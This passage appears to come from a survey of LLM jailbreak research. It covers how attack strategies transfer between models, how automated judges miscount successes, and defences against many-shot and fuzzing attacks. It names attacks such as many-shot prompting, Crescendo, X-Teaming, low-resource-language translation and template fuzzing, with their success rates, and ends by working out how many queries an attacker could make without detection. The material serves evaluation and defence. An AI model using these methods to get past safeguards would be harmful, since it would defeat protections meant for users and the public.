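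### Does a winning strategy carry over to the next model?

The combination that works best on one model often isn't the best on another. Across the eight models tested in *FuzzLLM*, six of the seven combinations came first on at least one model, although some of the margins were tiny. Role play alone worked best on LongChat, but on GPT-4 it succeeded only 5.5% of the time. The average there for all seven combinations was 13.5%, so an attacker would have done better, on average, by choosing one at random. The same combination did come first on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, perhaps because the same company trained them.

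Recent models also differ in which attacks work best on them. Struppek and colleagues found that some kinds of opening worked on most models and others on only one or two. An opening tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 55% of requests, 22 percentage points more than the best general one. In the strict comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Crescendo did best on three of four targets. On GPT-5, the most resistant target, X-Teaming had a success rate of 25%, compared with 18% for Crescendo.

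Broader knowledge seems to transfer better between models. Mastermind collected its strategies on one Llama model and later succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests against that model. It did about as well on Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. But it searched for a new combination of strategies on each target, so the results show that the collection is reusable, not that any single combination is. Zhang and colleagues tested components of Crescendo and X-Teaming on a few models and combined the best ones. The resulting attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 targets.

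A tester therefore has good reason to start with strategies that worked on earlier models, but should rank them again on the new one. A simple check is to run the previously top-ranked strategy and a randomly chosen one on the same new requests, with the same number of queries for each. If the top-ranked strategy does no better, the old ranking is of little use on the new model.

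## What counts as a successful attack

The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate more than twentyfold. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same 900 responses to jailbreak attempts and asked which responses complied with the harmful request. The share judged compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge.

### Responses that are hard to classify

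The simplest rule counts every response that isn't a refusal as a success, but such a response can still be useless. Bin Safi's test set included 100 responses to encoded or disguised requests. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 99 of them as non-refusals and none as compliant. Counting non-refusals would therefore give a success rate of 99% for an attack that produced no harmful answers.

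An answer can also sound dangerous but be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, cites work from 2024 and 2025 that found many apparent jailbreaks were made up or useless in practice. Whether such answers should count depends on the purpose of the test. The audit's human labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. HarmBench's rule also accepts a clear attempt. Counting attempts is reasonable when testing refusal training, which has failed whether or not the instructions work, but it is a poor measure of danger because faulty instructions may not help anyone.

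Some jailbreaks produce a refusal and a harmful answer in the same response. These should count as successes because the refusal doesn't make the answer less usable. Studies also differ on whether to judge a model's reasoning. Struppek and colleagues counted harmful details in the written reasoning of open models, while Bin Safi's judges received only the final answer. Judging only the final answer makes more sense for a service that hides the reasoning.

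Finally, a model may answer because the question is fairly harmless. For *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote and collected 160 questions that break large AI companies' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. Without any attack, eight models answered 40% of them on average. The rate was 86% for political campaigning and 3% for illegal activities. Six categories in which the models were permissive accounted for about four-fifths of the answers.

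If a model would answer a question without a jailbreak, counting its answer as a success overstates the attack's effect. A jailbreak can even lower the success rate. On questions about impersonation, jailbreaks that the team had developed against another model succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 89% for the questions alone.

These are the verdicts that three possible rules would give:

| Response | No refusal phrase | Any attempt to comply | Accurate, harmful help |
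|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled, or only repeats the question | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Detailed but false | Success | Success | Failure |
| Refusal followed by a usable answer | Failure | Success | Success |
| Ordinary facts with little potential for harm | Success | Success | Failure |

Even careful rules don't cover every reply. For example, a model asked how to steal card data may explain how to protect it, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. When Bin Safi decided to count such replies as evasions, the non-refusal rate measured by one judge rose by 8.9 percentage points. That ruling and two later ones raised the rate from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share of responses that the judge counted as compliant rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, because all three rulings concerned the boundary between refusal and evasion.

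### Do jailbroken answers lose quality?

Obscuring a request to get past a model's safety training can also make the request harder for the model to understand. Chu and colleagues found that translating requests into Zulu worked on 18% of questions for Vicuna, a small open model, and 76% for GPT-4. They suggest that Vicuna may not have understood the prompts.

Among the chat-template attacks described earlier, replacing the whole template clearly reduced a model's accuracy on general knowledge, while small changes barely affected it. Because general-knowledge questions have known answers, a tester can compare the model's accuracy on them with and without a jailbreak. This shows whether the attack damages the model's general ability, but not whether a particular set of harmful instructions is correct. Checking the instructions requires someone who knows the subject, since a judge without this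 knowledge may give full marks to fluent but invented instructions.

### The kinds of judge

People usually provide the reference labels, although they work slowly and don't always agree. In Bin Safi's study, two people labeled the same 40 responses from one target model, choosing from six labels, and agreed on 85% of them. For a second target model, they agreed on 79% of 38 responses.

Some tests use questions with fixed answers, like the yes-or-no personality questions in the many-shot experiments, so that success is easy to judge. Yu and colleagues point out that using only such questions limits what a fuzzer can test.

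Phrase matching checks a response for standard refusals such as "I cannot" and counts the response as a success if it finds none. It takes almost no time, but it misses harmful answers that come with a refusal or a warning, and it mistakenly counts nonsense as a success.

A classifier learns from labelled responses. HarmBench includes one built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Such a classifier takes little compute to run and gives consistent results, but it may do badly on responses unlike its training data.

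The remaining option is to prompt a general language model for a verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which covers 37 models and five kinds of prompt, treats each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. Chu and colleagues' results show why the prompt matters. They compared three automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 640 responses. A language model that gave a single overall verdict agreed with the people on 67% of responses, compared with 76% for phrase matching. The model often accepted responses that only reworded the question.

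The researchers' own judge, GPT-4 Turbo prompted with three worked examples, agreed with the human judges 95% of the time. It checks separately whether the response adds anything to the question, whether it gives the attacker the information they wanted, and whether it contains any of the requested content. The attack counts as successful only if all three answers are yes.

### How Yu and colleagues built LLM-Fuzzer's judge

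Yu and colleagues needed a judge fast enough to score tens of thousands of responses. They inserted 100 questions into each of their 77 seed templates, sent the prompts to ChatGPT and collected 7,700 responses. Four of the researchers labelled all of them by hand in about three days and voted on the unclear ones.

They used 80% of the labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and kept the other 20% for validation. No question appeared in both parts. On the validation set, the judge was right 96.16% of the time and did better than four alternatives:

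| Judge | Accuracy | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| Trained RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

Based on the figures, about 35% of the validation responses were harmful, so a judge that called every response harmless would have been right about 65% of the time. The moderation service did slightly better, at 67.6%, but caught only one in eight harmful responses.

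The comparison also favours RoBERTa, which was trained on thousands of the team's own labels, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had only a prompt. The validation questions were new, but the templates and the target model were the same as in training. During fuzzing, RoBERTa judged responses to new templates, often from other models. Its accuracy could be lower there, but the validation test didn't measure this. RoBERTa also reads at most 512 tokens, so it can miss harmful material late in a long response.

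### High agreement can hide a bad judge

Researchers often defend an automated judge by reporting how often it agrees with another one. In Anthropic's many-shot replication, GPT-4's labels agreed with HarmBench's on 91% of 200,000 responses, which left about 18,000 in dispute. Only HarmBench labeled 77% of the disputed responses harmful, and only GPT-4 labeled the other 23% harmful. The overall attack success rate was therefore about five percentage points higher with HarmBench's labels, a difference that could easily reverse the order of two attacks with similar results. After reading many of the disputed responses, the team concluded that HarmBench's label was more likely to be the wrong one.

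Two judges can agree on most responses even when one of them never detects a successful attack. In a second set of 900 responses, from Gemma-3-12B, Bin Safi's reference judge classified 128 as compliant. Llama-3.1-8B classified none as compliant, yet the two judges agreed on 78% of all responses because most were clear refusals. A developer who relied on Llama as the judge would have concluded that Gemma resisted every attack.

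The smaller judges mostly mistook compliance for evasion. Bin Safi's rubric defined evasion as retreating into fiction, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail, but many jailbreaks ask for harmful detail in those forms. The reference judge found that 26 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to fictional prompts were compliant. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged none of them compliant, while the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b judged all 26 compliant. This kind of error especially distorts comparisons of attacks, because it undercounts the successes of some attacks much more than others.

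Three judges with eight or nine billion parameters caused most of the spread. Without them, the highest compliance rate was 2.0 times the lowest on the Qwen responses and 2.7 times on the Gemma responses. Size alone doesn't determine how many successes a judge finds, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more than the larger gpt-oss-120b.

In a sample of the Qwen responses, weighted to represent the full set, human labellers counted 27.1% as compliant and the reference judge counted 16.5%. The effective sample size was only 59, so the human figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, but the gap is still evidence that the judge missed some successes.

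*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the opposite problem, in which judges count too many successes. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and obtained human labels for 6,642 responses. They then tested four common judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing.

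To save labelling time, the researchers had kept only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT's, had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify, and left difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that the judges are wrong about half of all responses. The audit also couldn't find harmful responses that StrongREJECT's judge had missed. Bin Safi's set included every response, so it could reveal missed successes. Judges can err in either direction, and the choice of sample affects which errors a study finds.

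Other recent comparisons also found large differences. In *MultiBreak*, two newer safety classifiers gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same attacks on two small models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts, even when the judges were similar in design. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

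Similar totals are only weak evidence that two judges agree on which responses are unsafe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 responses as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. Given these totals, they disagreed on at least 14 responses and could have disagreed on as many as 286. To judge GPT-4o's reliability, a reader needs to know how many responses both marked as unsafe.

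### When harmful responses are rare

A judge with high accuracy can still report mostly false successes when harmful responses are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 1% are harmful, and the judge is right 96% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses. It correctly flags 96 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly flags 396 (4%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 96 of the 492 reported successes are real, and the reported success rate is 4.9% when the true rate is 1%.

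The proportion of flagged responses that are really harmful is called precision. If $h$ is the share of responses that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hs}{hs + (1-h)f}$$

With the same judge and 10,000 responses, precision rises quickly as harmful responses become more common:

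| Harmful responses | Real successes flagged | False successes | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 96 | 396 | 20% |
| 10% | 960 | 360 | 73% |
| 35% | 3,360 | 260 | 93% |
| 50% | 4,800 | 200 | 96% |

LLM-Fuzzer's judge has a lower false-alarm rate, but its precision also falls when harmful responses are rare. On the validation set, where about 35% of responses were harmful, its precision was about 95%. If only 1% were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to 26%. A judge that works well on successful old jailbreaks can therefore be unreliable on a new model that refuses nearly everything.

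A tester who knows both error rates can correct the reported success rate $r$:

$$h = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the first example, this gives $(0.0492 - 0.04)/(0.96 - 0.04) = 0.01$, the true rate. The correction is fragile when successes are rare. If the tester believed the false-alarm rate was 4.5% instead of 4%, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but doesn't add the harmful responses the judge missed, so it would help little with a judge like Llama-3.1-8B. The tester also has to measure precision separately for each attack and target, because precision changes with the share of harmful responses.

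### Why searching makes the errors worse

An attack that makes many attempts gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to some question, and the judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

The chance that at least one attempt is wrongly judged successful grows with the number of attempts, and can be almost 100% after 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested an attack called best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the prompt, and found that it benefited disproportionately from these false successes.

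The calculation treats the judge's mistakes as independent, but a fuzzer can make them systematic. When a template produces a harmless response that the judge marks as harmful, the fuzzer adds the template to its pool and rewards it. It then makes similar templates, whose responses the judge may mislabel in the same way. The search can therefore produce more false successes without getting better at jailbreaking the model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by their judge could misguide the fuzzer.

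Using the same judge for the final score preserves these mistakes. Chu and colleagues point out that it can also bias comparisons between attacks. Developers often use their own judge to determine when their attack should stop, then use it to score rival attacks that were built around a different judge. This favors their attack, because only theirs has searched for responses that their judge accepts. Using an independent judge removes this advantage, but two judges with similar training may still make the same mistakes, so people need to check a sample of the successes from each attack.

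### Why the best template needs fresh questions

Luck inflates a winning template's score, as it did in the earlier example of choosing among strategy combinations. If a fuzzer tries $m$ templates on the same $N$ questions, each with a true success rate of $p$, and their results vary independently, the highest observed rate will be about

$$p + z_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Here $z_m$ is the expected value of the largest of $m$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 3 for $m = 500$. LLM-Fuzzer's larger test used roughly 500 templates and 100 questions. With $N = 100$ and $p = 0.5$, the top-scoring template would appear to work on 65% of questions although its true rate is 50%. The bias is smaller if one template is clearly better than the rest, because it would not need much luck to score highest.

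The search can also fit its templates to the questions, because a fuzzer makes new templates from earlier ones that did well. After many rounds, their wording may suit the topics in that set. Neither effect raises the best template's score on questions that were not used in the search, such as those Yu and colleagues used to test their best templates on other models.

The final test of a template needs both new questions and a different judge. If a template succeeds because the judge mistakes the style of its answers for compliance, it will also succeed on new questions with the same judge. The questions should be new in substance, since a reworded version of an old request may only test whether the template still works on that request.

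### One attack can have several success rates

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these errors. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 2\%$, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. A developer who says the model resists 98% of attempts and an attacker who says the method works 87% of the time within 100 attempts could therefore both be accurate.

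The single-attempt success rate isn't enough to predict the result of repeated attempts, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a 4% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none. The average for a single attempt is 2%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 49% of questions. Repeating a prompt also rarely helps if the software always picks the model's most likely token, because the response will normally be the same.

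Success rates also depend on what counts as one attack. LLM-Fuzzer's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 57.8% with its best template, 85.0% with its five best templates combined and 90% with a separate search for each question. The single-template rate is the best estimate for someone who copies a prompt from the internet, while the 90% rate applies to an attacker with time and a large query allowance.

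Chu and colleagues limited this problem by scoring one response per question for nearly every attack. The exception was an attack that changes the settings for choosing tokens. It got 50 responses per question and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

The denominator can also change the rate. If an attack makes 10 attempts on each of 100 questions and gets 100 harmful responses, its success rate per response is 10%. Its success rate per question could be anywhere from 10%, if those responses all came from 10 questions, to 100%, if each question produced one. In Bin Safi's study, gpt-oss-20b classified 24.8% of all responses from Qwen2.5-7B as compliant, but 40.5% of those that were not refusals.

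Researchers must also decide whether to count invalid responses in the total. In the knowledge-distillation study that compared human and automated labels, GPT-4o labeled 311 responses to Swahili prompts: 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if the invalid responses are counted and 59% if they are excluded.

### What the benchmarks provide

HarmBench's test set has 400 harmful requests. Half are standard requests in six areas, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The benchmark also includes a classifier and published results for 18 models, which are meant to make attacks easier to compare. But researchers often use the requests with a different judge, as Anthropic did, so readers can't tell from the phrase "success on HarmBench" alone how success was judged.

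StrongREJECT's trained judge gives each response a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it scored above 0.5. Partial scores can capture degrees of harmfulness, but the reported result depends on how they are summarized. If every response scores 0.6, the average is 60%, while the share above the cut-off is 100%. A high score also doesn't prove that a response is harmful. Among the responses above the cut-off, the most common human label was the lowest of five possible ratings, which was for an explicit refusal. Those responses came from attacks on four open models, so this isn't a general error rate for StrongREJECT.

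JailbreakRadar runs 17 attacks on nine models, using the same questions and the same judge where possible. That makes it better for comparing attacks than success rates collected from different papers. Its ten questions per category are enough to show that some categories are much easier to attack than others, but a single question changes a model's score for a category by ten percentage points.

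The choice of questions also affects the result. In Bin Safi's tests, attacks avoided refusal on 58.1% of prompts based on the public set MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% of those based on AdvBench. Adjusting for the different topics reduced the gap to 11.4 points, which could have been due to chance. Chu and colleagues criticise AdvBench for repetition because 24 of its requests concern bombs. A model trained well on that subject could score several points better without being safer on others.

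### What a report needs to state

Bin Safi proposes eight items that should accompany any jailbreak rate, including the exact identity of the judge and its full label counts. Combined with the other studies, these suggest the following minimum:

- **The target:** the exact model version, the date, any safety filters, and the settings for choosing tokens. Chu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months and found that most attacks became less effective after an update in February 2024.
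- **The questions:** where they came from, how the researchers chose them, and how often the model answered them with no attack. Removing every question that the model answers when asked plainly makes the no-attack rate zero by design.
- **The rule for success:** the full instructions to the judge, with decisions on false answers, partial answers and written reasoning.
- **The judge:** its version, the number of verdicts per response, and how the researchers combined them. The report should give both error rates against human labels for the same attacks and models, and the number of responses under each label. Zero compliant answers beside hundreds of evasive ones would be a reason to read the evasive ones.
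- **The attempts:** the number of queries, restarts and templates per question, and whether one success was enough.
- **The denominator:** whether the rate is per response, per conversation or per question, and what happened to blank or invalid responses.
- **The selection:** how many templates or strategies the researchers tried, and whether the final questions and judge played any part in choosing the winner.
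- **The uncertainty:** the number of questions and independent runs, with an interval around the rate. Ten attempts on one question are not equivalent to one attempt on ten questions, so the interval has to allow for repeated use of the same question.

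## Defences and how much they achieve

The simplest way to measure a defence is to run the same attack with and without it and compare the success rates. Many-shot jailbreaking allows a second measure, because its power law predicts how many more demonstrations the attacker will need once the defence is in place.

### Training and the power law

An attacker needs $n = \left(\frac{C}{L-K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$ shots to bring the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer down to $L$, where $C$ is the intercept, $\alpha$ the exponent and $K$ the floor. The table starts from the earlier invented values ($C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $K = 0$ and $L = 1$) and changes one at a time. The prompt lengths are based on 340 tokens per shot, roughly the average in the longest prompts that Anthropic sent to Claude 2.0.

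| Effect of training | Shots needed | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 34,000 |
| $C$ doubles | 400 | 136,000 |
| $\alpha$ halves | 10,000 | 3.4 million |
| $K$ rises to 0.5 | 400 | 136,000 |
| $K$ rises to 1 or more | No number is enough | – |

A million-token context window can hold 400 of these demonstrations but not 10,000. Only the last change stops the attack at every length.

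Raising the intercept $C$ can still help a lot if the curve is already shallow. With an exponent of 0.05, a 10% rise in $C$ multiplies the number of shots an attack needs by $1.1^{20}$, or almost seven. But an attacker can cancel this benefit by adding a second jailbreak that lowers $C$ by a similar proportion.

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law at several points during ordinary safety training. They measured insults during supervised fine-tuning, and both insults and deception during reinforcement learning. Each time, the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. (One caption in the paper says that the intercept fell, which contradicts the text and seems to be a slip.)

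The team also checked whether the rise was a side effect of how reinforcement learning changes probabilities in general. Such training can concentrate a model's probability on its most likely answers, which makes all other answers less likely. Rescaling Claude 2.0's probabilities to undo this lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the total rise during training.

The team then trained models on many-shot prompts. The supervised version, described earlier, used harmless answers to prompts with up to ten demonstrations. The reinforcement-learning version used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. Both versions raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged and did not significantly change the floor $K$. Raising the share of many-shot prompts in the reinforcement-learning mix to as much as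 half made no qualitative difference.

These experiments show that more of the same training is unlikely to remove the weakness. But the paper reports the results as likelihoods, so it doesn't show how often the newly trained models would have complied. Some of the rise in the intercept may also reflect a change in the model's style. During reinforcement learning, the harmless answers in the test became less likely too, probably because the model had developed its own way of phrasing them.

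### Can different training flatten the curve?

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the model refusing or answering politely, and half of these used made-up role labels in the invented dialogue. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve in-context learning.

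They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the service deletes the model's real role markers from anything a user submits, so the attacker has to use made-up labels. These are the percentages of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, from 100 attacks per test set with the longest prompts they used (48 shots, or 28 for the third set).

| Test set | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
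|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insults | 96 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, although the training had covered only the first set and the insults. On three of them, the curve stopped falling, so extra demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the first set, it still fell, but about half as steeply as with only the markers removed.

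Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels, without which the training did not generalise. But the two teams also chose different test lengths relative to training. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on no more than 48. They never tested their model on attacks longer than those in its training, so the curves may not stay flat for longer attacks.

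They estimate that the attack would start to work again on the first set at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They say the model can't take a prompt that long because its context window is 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so researchers could test the estimate on the same model.

Removing the markers was effective against harmful questions, which was surprising because unusual labels had made the attack no weaker, and possibly stronger, on Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small Llama model couldn't make sense of the new labels. If so, sanitisation would protect a more capable model less.

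The researchers checked more thoroughly than most whether their defence harmed ordinary use. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous than the original did, and it learned a new pattern from examples equally well. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 7.73 out of 10 against the original's 7.85, a difference well within chance. It did worse in long everyday conversations, where Claude rated the original's replies better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model's replies had less explanation and fewer lists, which the researchers think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations could fix.

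Another variant also trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the invented dialogue. This flattened the curve very well, perhaps because the model learned to better distinguish its own turns from fake ones. Ackerman and Panickssery dropped the idea because it might also have taught the model the harmful behaviour.

Other training methods have had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model to resist attacks over several turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, MTSA cut the many-shot attack's success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 28%, and MUSE cut it to 25%. After MUSE training, the model also refused 28% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones, up from 9%. Its score on school mathematics fell from 78.1 to 75.8.

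### Training on a fuzzer's output

To train a model on fuzzed attacks, Goel and colleagues collected 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken Gemma 7B, paired each one with a safe response to the same question, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They then ran TurboFuzzLLM again with the same budget of 4,000 queries, and also retried the old templates:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
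| New search: questions answered, of 200 | 100% | 26% |
| New search: queries per success | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| New search: templates that worked | 30 | 26 |
| Old templates: questions answered, of 100 | 100% | 35% |
| Old templates: success rate of the best one | 75% | 16% |

The second search, run after training, found nearly as many working templates as the first, but each accounted for an average of two newly answered questions, down from almost seven. Running the fuzzer again was a better test than only replaying the old prompts, because the search could adapt to the model's new behaviour.

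However, the same questions appear in the training data and in both tests, so the results don't show how well the defence works on new requests. The 35% figure is also worrying because it shows that one round of fine-tuning did not fully remove even the attacks it covered. The training data included successful prompts built from those templates and questions, but the model still answered about a third of the questions when the team tried the templates again.

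Goel and colleagues give no figures for how their fine-tuned model handles harmless requests. It may refuse some of them, because all its training pairs taught it to respond safely to an attack. *C-ΔΘ* reports that models fine-tuned on refusals alone began to refuse many ordinary requests. A developer would need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests before deploying it.

### Adding text to the prompt

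Some defences add text around the user's message without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two of these on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots.

In-context defence put 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the attack. At 205 shots, it lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. A second defence placed a short warning before the attack and another after the final question, and lowered the rate to 2%.

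These figures are for deception according to the paper's main text, but for questions from all four categories according to the appendix. The appendix is probably right. The undefended attack had succeeded on 73% of deception questions at 205 shots, but its average across the four categories was 59%, close to the 61% here.

In the first defence, harmful demonstrations outnumbered refusals by ten to one. More refusals might have helped, but the team considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack. The warning needed no such adjustment, since it remained effective at every length tested. The team left its effect on harmless requests to future work. Telling a model that each request may be a trick could easily make it too cautious.

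Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds a single harmful question and a refusal after the user's question. These are its results on HarmBench, in per cent. Crescendo and X-Teaming are the multi-turn attacks described earlier.

| Model | Many-shot | With SafeEnd | Crescendo | With SafeEnd | X-Teaming | With SafeEnd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
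| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

The defence also remained effective as the attacker added demonstrations. With up to 256 demonstrations, the attack's success rate stayed at about 4% or less on the two small models and about 2.5% or less on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

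#### Why the position matters

On Llama-3.1-8B, the many-shot attack succeeded 58% of the time when the safe example came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. Putting ten refusals at the start, a version of in-context defence, lowered the rate only to 55%. The position of the refusal therefore matters much more than the number of refusals. This also suggests that the second half of Anthropic's warning accounted for most of its effect, although that team did not test the halves separately.

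Chen and colleagues explain the effect as a safety update that moves the activation of the harmful question back to where the model would refuse it. That can't be literally true, because these models process text from left to right. They have already computed the question's activations when they reach the safe example, and later text cannot change them. The example must instead affect the reply directly, perhaps because a refusal is now the most recent pattern in the prompt. This simpler explanation also fits the results on position.

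#### Costs and doubts

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. The average score over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6 on Llama-3.1-8B, and false refusals on XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On a second set of harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B's false refusals rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. With a 64-shot prompt, SafeEnd's extra text added about 0.05 seconds.

The zeros in the table still need an explanation. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both multi-turn attacks to exactly 0.0% on all four models and two sets of questions, although one attack had previously succeeded every time on GPT-4o. An automated classifier judged the responses, and it would mark a reply as harmless if the model answered the safe example instead of the user's question. The attack would then score zero. The good benchmark results suggest that this doesn't happen with ordinary questions, but ruling it out for attacks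 would require checking the responses.

The attacks in these tests also made no attempt to counter the added example. Chen and colleagues call for tests with attackers who adapt.

### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also have a separate program check the model's inputs and outputs, without changing the model or the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes two such programs. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's output as it is generated, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

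The "constitution" is a set of written rules defining harmful and acceptable content. The developers use it to generate artificial training examples, and they add a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

According to the paper, the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking as well as gradient-based attacks. This makes sense because the classifier reads only the output, not the demonstrations. Another hundred shots would change what the model is likely to write, but the classifier's task would stay the same. The input classifier supports it by catching prompts that try to get the model to disguise its answer.

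A classifier that checks only the output can miss harm that depends on the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore introduces exchange classifiers, which evaluate the output in context to catch such harm. However, this may again expose the classifier to manipulation, since its input includes whatever the attacker wrote in the conversation.

#### The cost of checking everything

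Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive. The newer system uses a cascade, in which a cheap check covers all the traffic and passes on only what it flags. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the first flags a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2$$

If the first check uses 1% as much compute as generating the answer, and flags 5% of exchanges for a second check that uses 30%, the two together add 2.5% on average. Running the second check on every exchange would add 30%. The first check can also be a probe on activations the model has already computed.

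The second check runs only on exchanges that the first one flags, so it cannot catch an attack that the first one misses. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. The cascade also reduces false alarms. If the first check flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system interrupts only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The first check can therefore be overcautious without causing many interruptions.

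In a million exchanges that include 100 attacks, this hypothetical system would stop 93 attacks but, even with that small false-alarm rate, would also interrupt about 500 harmless exchanges. A classifier for a public service therefore needs a strict limit on false alarms as well as a high detection rate.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. The first tier, according to OpenAI's description quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology. Checking for a topic is much easier than checking for harmful intent, so it suits a first stage.

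### Control over the conversation and the account

The standard many-shot attack requires a made-up conversation history. A service can block the simplest way of submitting one by storing the conversation on its own servers and accepting only the user's next message. This restriction inconveniences developers who use sample dialogues to show a model what they want, or who move conversations between products.

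It also does not stop an attacker from writing a whole dialogue inside a single message, which input sanitisation tries to make harder. It does nothing against Crescendo and similar attacks, where the conversation history is genuine.

Fuzzers have a different weakness, because their many failed attempts can get an account slowed down or suspended. If each query has an independent chance $d$ of triggering such a response, the chance of completing $q$ queries without one is

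$$(1-d)^q$$

If each query had a 2% chance of being detected (an invented figure), an attacker who needed 225 queries, the average for LLM-Fuzzer on GPT-3.5 Turbo, would have about a 1% chance of avoiding detection. The chance would be 67% with 20 queries, roughly what TurboFuzzLLM needed per success on GPT-4o, and 98% with one query, which can be enough for a many-shot prompt.

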